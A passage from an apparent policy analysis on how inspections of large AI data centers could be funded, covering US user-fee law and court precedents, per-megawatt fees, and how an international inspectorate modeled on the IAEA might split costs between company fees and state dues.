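The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952 lets US agencies charge for services to "identifiable recipients". The Supreme Court read that law narrowly in 1974, in a case about charges on cable television companies. Under its reading, an agency can charge a company for a benefit the company receives, such as a license, but a charge for protecting the public at large is closer to a tax, which only Congress can authorize. In a second case that year, the Court rejected annual charges that the Federal Power Commission had spread across the electricity and gas industries.

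Hourly charges for inspectors at a particular data center would probably pass this test. In 1979, a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's charges for routine inspections because plants need the inspections to keep their licenses. But a company that pauses voluntarily has no license at stake. The 1952 law also normally sends the money to the Treasury, so the inspectorate couldn't spend it unless Congress agreed.

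The fee per megawatt is harder to defend as a fee, because a 1 GW site would pay $77 million, about twice what it costs to inspect, and the rest would pay for inspections at other companies' sites. An agency couldn't impose that on its own, but Congress could authorize it, as it did for the NRC's annual fees in a separate law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld pipeline safety charges that Congress had told the Transportation Department to base on measures such as miles of pipe and volume carried. The Court held that Congress could delegate the task with clear instructions, whether the charge was a fee or a tax. IT power or H100-equivalents would be a similar measure.

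A developer could avoid the legal question by hiring private inspectors under contract. That would be quick and may be the only option before Congress acts, but the developer would choose its own inspectors and could replace them. The arrangement would be much more credible if an independent body chose the inspectors and held the money.

### Who would pay for international inspectors

In the middle case, a worldwide program covering 200 sites would need to recover about $2.4 billion a year. The United States and China together owe about 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, or roughly $250 million, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. The whole budget is therefore around $560 million, less than a quarter of the AI program's cost. If states divided that cost in the same proportions, the other members would owe about $1.3 billion a year.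 Most of them have no AI data center large enough to inspect, so they would have good reason to refuse.

Many IAEA members also pay their dues late. In June 2026 the agency's director general warned that it could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not yet paid for the year, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The only penalty is the loss of voting rights for members more than two years behind. States can also give extra money for programs they favor, which can give them too much influence over the agency's priorities.

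Legal obligations haven't solved this. UN member states must pay their assessed dues, but Congress has capped what the United States pays toward peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*. In October, Stricker's *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) described limits on US funding for two international agencies that the State Department credits with advancing US security.

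Company fees would avoid some of these problems. An operator that didn't pay could lose permission to run its site, which is a far stronger penalty than losing a vote. There is some precedent for charging across borders. The FDA collects fees from foreign drug factories that supply the American market, and they pay $15,000 a year more than domestic ones. But an international body has no power to tax companies, so each country would have to pass its own law, collect the money and hand it over. A government in a dispute with the inspectors could withhold the money, just as it can withhold dues. Where the state owns the data centers, there is no difference between fees and dues, because the state pays both.

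The best arrangement is probably for companies to pay for inspectors at declared sites, a year in advance, and for governments to pay dues that cover headquarters and the search for undeclared sites. Each country's dues could be proportional to its share of the world's computing capacity. The United States would then pay most of the dues, and any country that left chips off its declaration would pay less. But the saving, about $76 a year for each H100-equivalent, would be too small to matter next to a government's other reasons for hiding chips.
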